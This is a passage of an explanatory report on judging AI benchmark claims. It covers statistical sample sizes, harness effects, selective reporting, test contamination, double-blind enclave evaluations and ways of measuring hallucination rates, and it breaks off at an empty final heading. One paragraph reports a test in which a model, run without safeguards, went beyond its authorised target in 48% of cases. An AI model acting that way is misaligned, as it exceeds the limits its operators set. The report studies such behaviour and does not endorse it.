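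### How many questions an error rate needs

Claims about reliability often concern error rates of a few per cent, where two points can be the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. OpenAI's launch page for Astra, for example, carried a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, for part of the same day, 2%. To tell two models with those true rates apart, a tester needs n independent items for each model, where

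n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.042 and p₂ = 0.02, the term in square brackets is 0.0598 and the squared difference is 0.000484, so n is about 970. About 410 items are enough if the tester only wants to check one model against a published 2% and the company used so many items that chance hardly affected its figure.

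Comparing models takes far more items when errors are rarer. Telling an error rate of 0.42% from one of 0.2% takes about 10,000 items per model, although the ratio between the rates is the same. These counts are for independent items, so a tester who takes many claims from each answer needs more items.

The standard error formula fails when a model makes no errors. CAISI lists GPT-5.5's score on a set of 30 mathematics problems as 100.0 ± 0.0, which implies no uncertainty about how the model would do on similar problems. A better method is to find the highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a perfect score. If the error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 30 correct answers, the true error rate could still be about 10%. Running the same 30 problems again does not help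 much, since the uncertainty is mainly about problems the model has not been tested on.

The same rule applies when a company reports a failure rate of zero. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, and that Astra did so in 0%. If the test had 50 cases, Astra's true rate could be as high as 6%, and if it had 300, as high as 1%. Either would be much lower than 48%, but the difference would matter to a company that runs the model a million times a day. A tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a rate is below 0.1%.

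### What the harness contributes

Adding more questions doesn't help when two testers use different harnesses. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. ARC Prize's two results for Astra on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% and 99.9%.

In July, OpenAI explained why Sol had done so badly. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so at the next move the model has its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also deletes the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

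OpenAI argues that testing with the richer harness is fairer. Its models learned to work with access to their earlier reasoning, ChatGPT and Codex both preserve that reasoning, and any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI therefore contends that a test without these features measures a product few customers use. TNW criticizes how OpenAI presented the score but agrees that the features are documented and open to developers.

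ARC Prize defends its standard harness partly by arguing that a truly general AI should be able to win the games by deciding for itself what to write down. The standard harness also lets anyone who repeats the test read everything the model carries from one move to the next. Under the other harness, part of what the model carries over is hidden reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see, so a rerun can confirm the score but can't show how the model used its memory.

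The like-for-like comparison with Sol remains 62.7% against 7.8%, with both scores from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Sol has no score on those games with the richer harness. Its 38.3% can't be used instead because it comes from the public games, and Sol scored higher on those than on the unpublished games even with the standard harness. If the richer harness roughly tripled Sol's score on the unpublished games too, Sol would reach about 22%. Astra's 99.9% would still be four to five times Sol's score, but not the thirteen times that comparing 99.9% with 7.8% suggests.

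Other models may gain just as much. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports that its product raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company is advertising its product, and if it used the public games, its result isn't comparable with Astra's, because a developer can study those games while building the harness. But if the result holds on unpublished games, a score near 100% no longer distinguishes Astra from a model that scores half as high under the standard harness.

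Mixed comparisons are common. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight had rerun the competing models under one setup, and 22 had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. A reader can't tell how much of the difference between scores in such a table comes from the models rather than the test setups.

### Choosing which result to publish

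A company can also raise a score without changing the test, by running it many times and publishing the best result. If a single run has a standard error of 2 points, the best of two runs will be about 1 point above the true average, the best of ten about 3, and the best of 27 about 4. A tester can detect this by rerunning the test enough times to notice a gap of that size.

Astra's 99.9% is the best of six results with the richer harness, one for each effort level. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. Choosing the best result added little over a point, but such a choice mattered much more in an earlier case. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, a company executive said it could score over 25% on FrontierMath, the hard mathematics benchmark. BusinessGhana reported that the model OpenAI released the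 following spring scored around 10% when Epoch tested it. The higher figure probably came from a version with more computing power, and OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch also used a newer edition of the test and probably a different setup.

Companies can also choose which version of a model to report. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google.

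Researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much a company could gain by keeping only the better score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary luck. Two versions of a larger model, which did about equally well on internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

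With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by chance. Real differences between versions would add to this, but the researchers' estimates of the total are inconsistent. They estimate a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena and felt that the site treated it unfairly. They disclosed this, and the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the Arena.

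Trying many versions is a normal part of developing a model, and the one with the highest score may be the best. Its score will still be too high on average, because the company chose it for a score that was partly luck. The company can correct this by testing the chosen version again and publishing the new score.

That remedy works only if the published score came from the model customers can get. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the public one. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a related accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on early problems at the services running the model. His response did not settle whether the tested and released versions were the same. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said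 the company had fudged the results.

Rerunning GPQA Diamond would not have exposed the problem, because a company can report one benchmark accurately and another misleadingly. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest positive gap in Epoch's table, but that gap is only 2.8 points, well within the margin of error, and Vals AI's score is almost the same as Meta's.

A company can also report every score accurately but leave out the benchmarks on which its model does badly. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro made it look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old. CAISI reproduced the GPQA Diamond score and found the two models within a point of each other on that test. On tests that DeepSeek had not reported, V4 Pro scored well below Opus 4.6, with 46% against 63% on a set of abstract puzzles and 44% against 60% on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. CAISI concluded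 that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, and outsiders can't rerun its private test. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which DeepSeek is not known to have done. Part of the gap may also exist because the training data for DeepSeek's model included public test questions, which a rerun on the same questions can't detect.

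## Keeping test questions and model weights confidential

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions before the test. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then nobody else can check their quality. The questions could also leak if the tester uses the company's programming interface, because they all pass through the company's computers. A tester could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but it would need the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and companies guard those closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that, to their knowledge, no outside tester has ever received a leading model's weights to protect a test.

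### How questions leak, and how to tell

Developers train language models on text from much of the web. Published benchmarks can be downloaded there, and individual questions can reappear, with their answers, in papers and forum posts. Coding tests are especially exposed when their solutions are in public repositories. Test questions can therefore end up in the training data by accident, though a company can also train on them deliberately.

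If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the test questions, and these are no easier or harder than the rest, its measured error rate will be (1 − m) times its real one. For example, a model that is really wrong 4% of the time and has memorised half the test will show an error rate of 2%. Contamination can therefore produce the kind of halving in error rate that companies like to advertise.

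Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xu and others as strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. That fraction is their own reading, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that the abstract of Xu's paper mentions only "substantial instances". Trask and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Schaeffer and others, which found that contamination raises scores more in larger models.

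The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data for the test questions, but few companies let outsiders do that. Companies may be able to allow such searches without handing over the data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project in which OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and the research group EleutherAI let outsiders query a non-public training set that they never received. A search for the exact wording would still miss translated or paraphrased questions.

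Testers who can't see a model's training data have to look for signs of memorisation in its scores. One method is to compare its scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training ended. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recall that GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. If all twenty had been equally hard for the model, the chance of its ten successes all being on the old problems would be about 1 in 185,000. Luck therefore can't plausibly explain the gap, but the recent problems may have been harder. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new contest problems because each one is safe only for models whose training ended before it appeared.

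Another method is to change the questions. Some benchmarks generate new versions from a template, with different names or numbers and a newly calculated answer. If the correct answer changes from 42 to 57 and the model still replies 42, it has probably memorised the original. A lower score on the new versions is weaker evidence of memorisation, because awkward numbers can make a problem harder. A good score doesn't prove much either if the company trained the model on thousands of problems from the same template.

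Testers can also publish some of their questions, keep the others private and compare the scores. Artificial Analysis does this with its test of factual knowledge, which awards a net score between −100 and 100. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the results for 86 models in October 2026. The correlation between public and private scores was 0.991, where 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

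This is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public questions, which would have raised the public scores. The evidence comes mainly from the average, because the correlation would be the same if every model had gained ten points on the public questions. The two sets may differ slightly in difficulty, so a small leak could go unnoticed.

A single model could still have gained quite a lot from memorised questions. With a correlation of 0.991, the typical distance from the trend line is √(1 − 0.991²), or about 13%, of the standard deviation in scores. If the standard deviation is 30 points, which is only a guess, that distance is about 4 points, so a model that had gained 6 points from memorisation would hardly stand out.

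The comparison also can't detect a leak that affected both sets. The private questions may have leaked too, because Artificial Analysis sends them through the companies' interfaces. Version 1.1 is an older test with its "saturated" questions removed, presumably those that most models already answered correctly, so its private questions had probably been sent through those interfaces before. Removing the saturated questions may also have removed some evidence of leaks, since a public question that many models had memorised would be among the first removed.

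### What the company sees during a private test

Truong and colleagues compare private AI tests with the SAT, the American college admission test, whose questions are confidential while in use. A student who has taken the SAT remembers little of it and tells few people. But an AI company receives the full text of every question whenever someone runs the test, and can store it. It doesn't receive the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of the answers.

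Testers usually protect their questions with a contract in which the company promises not to log them. Providers often sell this as "zero data retention". Google's researchers say that such promises have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that customers have no evidence that the software works as promised.

Events in November 2026 supported Kang's objection. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to various AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Some of the secrets leaked, and Kang reports that the failures included requests sent under zero data retention. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, then removed 125 connections from its list of those eligible for the zero data retention label. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private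 Inference* that OpenRouter also cut off three providers.

These were mostly companies that host other people's models, and the secrets were not test questions, so the episode is not evidence that a leading developer has trained on a private test. But a tester could use the same method by planting an invented fact in the private questions and asking later models about it. If a model gives the fact, it must have learned it from the leaked questions. If no model does, the questions may still have leaked, because a company can use them without training on the sentence that contains the fact.

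### The double-blind pilot

In summer 2026 Google DeepMind tried a method that relies less on promises. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. Google supplied the model and the cloud computer, and OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, contributed unused questions from the reserve set of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test with them. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

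Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that aims more to make audits of AI companies possible than to carry them out. He has said that AVERI took no payment for the pilot. It refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit, but a prompt normally sits unencrypted in memory while a model processes it (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). With an enclave, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.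 A technician who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

The users also need to know which program is running in the enclave, since a malicious one could send their data out. The chip therefore produces a signed report called an attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate authenticating that key. Users send a random number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

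A hash is useful only to someone who knows what software it belongs to. Ideally the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, so that anyone can build it and compare the hashes. If the software has been substituted, one honest person who reports a mismatch is enough to expose it.

This protects one user from the owner of the computer. In a double-blind test, two users also want protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. The millionaires could both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and then enter their fortunes. An AI test is harder because the code contains secrets, such as how Google runs its model or how the tester grades the answers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts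 of its code. A tool then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out.

In outline, the procedure is as follows:

1. The company gets its weights and the code that runs the model ready, and the tester does the same with its questions and code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it one extra power, to switch the enclave off.
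3. Both sides request the signed report and compare the hashes with the ones they expect.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its material in the right format, so that the other can write code that works with it.
5. Both sides upload the real material through encrypted connections. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it.
6. The results go to whoever the two sides chose in advance, and the enclave shuts down.

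In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt the results, and it graded them itself. According to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's account and the technical report, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score, so the public cannot learn from the pilot how safe the model is.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was not one of Google's best models, although the partners call it "frontier-class". Google had introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model of the 2.5 family, and by March 2026 had published test results for a successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Larger models need several, and the partners name encrypted clusters as their next goal.

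Computing increases by less than 5%, according to the technical report, although this figure comes from earlier measurements of the processor, not from the pilot. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and in people reviewing each other's code.

In an earlier trial, in 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the participants took 28 minutes on a joint call to agree on a test and run it, including 71 seconds for moving the data and computing. The trial used only public material. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but neither would have lost anything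 if the protection had failed, whereas in 2026 both sides used it for real secrets.

### How far the enclave can be trusted

The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer won't conspire against the user. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, the company from which AVERI wanted to hide the questions. Enclaves are meant to keep the cloud provider out, but Google also supplied the operating system inside the enclave, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. MINT Research reports that outsiders have validated how Google builds the operating system but can't reproduce a particular build, because the process uses private signing keys.

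A tester could rely less on Google by using an attestation service run by Intel, which Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* says is available to customers, but the tester still couldn't rebuild the operating system. Microsoft's cloud has a similar problem. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) demonstrated private chat with a model in an enclave there, but acknowledged that this required trusting Microsoft, whose code was closed.

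The check on hidden code was also incomplete. Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components proved too much work, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in, and AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor confine it to approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this. It therefore could not fully verify Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The pilot still protected well against accidents, such as a server logging the questions and a team later training on the logs. To get the questions, Google would probably have had to plan a leak and hide it from its partners.

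Enclaves can also fail through ordinary mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a system WhatsApp built to run AI on private messages. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists 28 problems, eight of them severe. One was that the system loaded some settings after computing the fingerprint. A malicious employee of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load harmful code, and the attestation would still have looked normal. Miller adds that one of the three providers OpenRouter cut off was apparently a company that runs models only in enclaves.

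If everything works, a double-blind test proves that the code both sides approved ran on the model the company supplied and that neither side saw the other's secrets, but not that customers get the same model. Google chose the weights that went into the enclave, and a company could supply a more careful version than the one it sells. Customers also use the model with a system prompt and safety filters, which may be missing from the test. The tester can look for large differences by asking both the enclave and the public service some questions it is willing to reveal, much as Artificial Analysis does with its mystery shoppers.

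A better check may become possible if companies serve their customers from enclaves too. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing this. If the attestation covered the weights as well as the code, a customer could check whether the model answering a question had the same fingerprint as the one an auditor had tested.

### Private questions, public design

An enclave also can't show whether the questions are good. The attestation would still be valid if the tester had written ambiguous questions or made mistakes in the answer key.

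Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules for marking answers and combining the marks. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Their main precedent is the SAT, whose owner, the College Board, keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST does something similar for face recognition, keeping its test images secret, often even after the test is over, and publishing its procedures and detailed results.

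One argument for secrecy draws on economic models in which someone rewards performance that others can fake. In most of these models, hiding or randomising part of the test discourages gaming. That result depends on what people do when they know the test. Training a model to memorise the answers to a medical exam teaches it nothing useful, but training it on a published list of topics may improve it. This is a reason to publish what a test covers even when the questions stay secret.

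They worry equally about private tests whose design isn't public. The owner of a private test may sell services to the companies it ranks, and outsiders can't see whether it favours its clients. Truong and colleagues see this risk in SEAL, a set of rankings for which the company Scale AI discloses only broad categories of tasks. The owner also decides who else may see the questions, which matters for a test like FrontierMath that an AI company helped to develop.

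Truong and colleagues seem mistaken to count the marking rules as private content, although elsewhere they call for transparent scoring criteria. Publishing the rules reveals no questions, and without the rules nobody can tell a wrong answer from a correct one that the grader failed to recognise.

The best argument for publishing everything is that outsiders can then find the test's mistakes, which only the owner can do if the test is private. Stanford's HELM project releases its questions, the models' answers and the scoring, so anyone who doubts a mark can check it. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is always right will show an error rate of 2%, and a model that has memorised the faulty key will appear perfect.

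Testers can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing questions once they stop using them. MLCommons built AILuminate with reserve sets of questions so that it could rotate them. Before each test, the owner could publish a hash of all the questions and answers without revealing anything about them. When the owner later released the set, anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that nothing had changed, and then look for errors in the answers. However, the company might already have replaced the model by then.

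## Measuring how often a model states false facts

Even a secret test with a perfect answer key can give a misleading hallucination rate, because the rate depends on what the tester asks and how they count errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 models got as few as 1% of their claims wrong on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. On the paper's own, harder test, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 72%. It could not search the web in either test.

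Testers mostly use short questions answered from memory, long answers split into separate claims, or answers drawn from a document they supply.

### Short questions answered from memory

The simplest test is to ask a model for a name, date or number and compare its reply with an answer key. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, works this way, but it is now too easy for models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with search, and OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the test's items contain mistakes, so there is little room left to improve.

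Artificial Analysis wanted a harder test that also took account of abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes how the firm produced the 6,000 questions the test launched with in November 2025. An automated agent running on GPT-5 took facts from authoritative publications and turned them into questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software. It then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or made sense only to someone with the source in hand. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The firm also made sure the questions were hard enough by trying them on models from many developers.

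During the test, models have no web search or other tools. They are prompted to give only the answer and told that saying they don't know is better than getting it wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is partly correct if it is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8. The firm chose this grader because its marks matched those of human markers more often than three other models' marks did.

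Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit other GPT-5 models, and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The prompt also discourages any words beyond the answer itself, which leaves little room for useful answers that express partial doubt, such as "probably 1912, but check". Because the firm selected hard questions, the results don't show how often a model is wrong about ordinary ones.

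### What the rate is a share of

If a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers and abstains a times, Artificial Analysis calculates two main figures:

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index, now called the net score, runs from −100 for a model that is always wrong to 100 for one that is always right. A model scores 0 if it abstains on everything or is right as often as it is wrong. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers.

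Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions. Model A gets 570 right and 370 wrong and abstains on 60. Model B gets 300 right and 100 wrong and abstains on 600. Both score 20 on the index, since each has 200 more right answers than wrong ones. Their error rates depend on the denominator:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37% | 10% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 39% | 25% |
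| Questions the model did not get right | 86% | 14% |

A company could call any of these a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis uses the last one, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't produce the right one. It doesn't measure how often a user will read something false, because that also depends on how much the model knows. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of them (26% of the remaining 84%).

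Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI reports 4.2%. Much of the difference comes from the denominator. The 51% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that Astra did not answer correctly, and its wrong answers came to about 19% of all questions. Easier questions could account for the rest of the difference. If Astra did not know the answer to only 8% of the questions on another test, and gave a wrong answer to 51% of those, it would be wrong on about 4% of the whole test, even though it guessed just as often when it did not know the answer.

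That calculation shows only that the two rates are compatible. OpenAI gave no formula for its rate, and its test probably concerns the model's own abilities rather than facts about the world. Astra's rate was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's on both tests. TNW reports that the rate fell from 92% to 51% on Artificial Analysis's test.

### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for version 1.1, the current version, which leaves out the saturated questions. Most models score lower on it than on the old version.

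Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its results page, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at maximum effort. When the benchmark launched a year earlier, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The questions are now harder, so the gap between the two scores understates the progress.

Fable's scores also imply that it still guesses a lot. A net score of 67 with 79% correct means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate must be near 57% (12/21). Because the rate depends only on the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the sample shrinks as the model knows more. Fable's has only about 630 questions, so chance alone could easily shift the estimate by two or three points.

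Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. In September the firm had given Argon 15%. Removing easy questions should hardly affect a rate that ignores correct answers, so the change more likely comes from a different effort setting or an updated model. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and Jackson and colleagues found that small models generally have less factual knowledge. It probably abstains on most questions, so someone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone could end up with one that has very little factual knowledge.

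### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others right. If it abstains on the other 400, it scores 600. If it guesses, it scores about 640 and ranks higher on accuracy, but it also makes about 360 false statements.

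Jackson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kalai and others, *Why language models hallucinate*, which argues that hallucinations persist because of this kind of scoring. Developers train models to score well, and guessing raises scores, so the training encourages models to guess.

A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a model loses t marks for a wrong answer and has a probability q of being right, a guess gains q − t(1 − q) marks on average. Guessing raises the expected score only if q is greater than t/(1 + t). With no penalty, any guess that could be right raises it. Artificial Analysis's net score uses t = 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues also consider a penalty of half a mark, which would lower the threshold to 33%. For drug doses, a hospital might want t = 9, which would raise the threshold to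 90%.

Penalizing wrong answers can reward excessive caution. A model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch, ahead of many useful ones. Even the most cautious model abstained on only 58% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index and gives accuracy twice the weight. With these weights, a model that gets 80% of the questions right and abstains on the rest gains from another guess only if the guess is more than about 71% likely to be right. For a model that gets 30% right and abstains on the rest, the threshold is about 42%, so models that know less have more reason to guess.

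The launch results partly support the argument about scoring. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. The prompt had told both models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, so they had probably learned to guess in training. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because several of Anthropic's models guessed far less even though they faced the same public benchmarks.

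Fan and colleagues studied when models guess by writing 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has usually seen traces of a real paper, which gives a guess some chance of being right, but has seen no traces of an invented one. If so, a test that uses only invented items will make models look more cautious than they are.

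### Long answers split into claims

Tests of short answers don't cover the explanations and summaries of evidence that many users want. To grade a long answer, testers usually have a language model split it into single, checkable claims. A program then checks each claim against the evidence it finds, and the hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail.

SAFE, the program most researchers use, runs five searches per claim but reads only the short extracts in Google's results. It can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deep inside a document, or accept a false one because an extract seems to support it.

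HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, uses more difficult subjects and a grader that reads the sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. After the first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. The grader, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, searches for the source, downloads web pages or PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

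A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. Someone who checked only whether the paper existed would have missed this error.

The two checks also make HalluHard's rates higher than the share of false statements, because a true statement with an invented citation counts as a hallucination. This rule makes sense for a lawyer or a researcher, who needs the source, but many other users care only whether the statement is true.

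Without web search, the hallucination rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. Search reduced Opus's rate to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's to 38.2%. Fan and colleagues did not test Gemini with search because their grader could not open the links it returned. These models date from 2025, and their replacements may do much better.

These averages combine two kinds of rate. For the legal, research and medical questions, the rate is the share of claims that fail. For coding, it is the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or installation command. Opus's 30.2% is the mean of three claim rates (33.0%, 29.6% and 29.2%) and one coding response rate (29.0%), so it is not a share of either claims or responses. Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each non-coding subject and checked at most five claims per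 answer. Checking a fixed number of claims from each answer stops a model from lowering its rate with a few short, safe answers.

Outside coding, hallucination rates rose over successive follow-up questions, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In coding the rate fell, apparently because users' requests became narrower, going from building a program to fixing one function.

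### From claims to whole answers

Even if a small share of a model's claims are false, a large share of its answers can contain a false claim. If each claim has the same probability h of being false, independently of the others, an answer with n claims has a 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ chance of containing at least one false claim. The answers that Fan and colleagues gave to human annotators contained about 12 claims each, so a conversation with three such answers contains about 36.

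| False claims | Answers with at least one (12 claims) | Conversations with at least one (36 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 17% |
| 1% | 11% | 30% |
| 2% | 22% | 52% |
| 5% | 46% | 84% |

Errors tend to cluster, because a model that starts from a wrong premise will probably make several false claims in a row. For a given rate of false claims, clustering lowers the share of answers that contain an error. If 1% of claims are false and every answer has 12 claims, that share could be anywhere from 1%, if some answers are entirely false and the rest entirely true, to 12%, if no answer has more than one false claim. If a company publishes only the rate per claim, readers can only guess where in that range its model falls.

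### Whether tests without web search matter

ChatGPT and its competitors can search the web, so a score measured without search may apply to a product that few people use. Search makes a large difference on SimpleQA, where models that use it come close to the highest score the test allows.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the benchmark, argues that a model needs knowledge to search well. If a user asks about "MCP" in a software context, the model should search for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs. A model without this knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get nothing useful. A model must also detect gaps in its knowledge, or it won't search at all.

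HalluHard shows that search solves one problem much better than the other. Fan and colleagues give these failure rates for the research questions:

| Model | Source missing or wrong, no search | Source missing or wrong, with search | Source doesn't support claim, no search | Source doesn't support claim, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

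With search, the models rarely cited a paper that didn't exist, but they still often made claims that the cited paper did not support. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. On the legal questions, search did not lower GPT-5.2's rate, which was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, a difference that chance could explain.

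Google's factuality benchmark, FACTS, includes a test in which models can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improve accuracy and that Google's own model leads the ranking. Google keeps some of the questions private and accepts other companies' models, which reduces but does not remove the risk of bias.

A model's score when answering from memory is still useful to anyone who runs the model without search or lets it decide when to search. For a chat product that searches before most answers, a test with search switched on is a much better guide.

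### Answers checked against a supplied document

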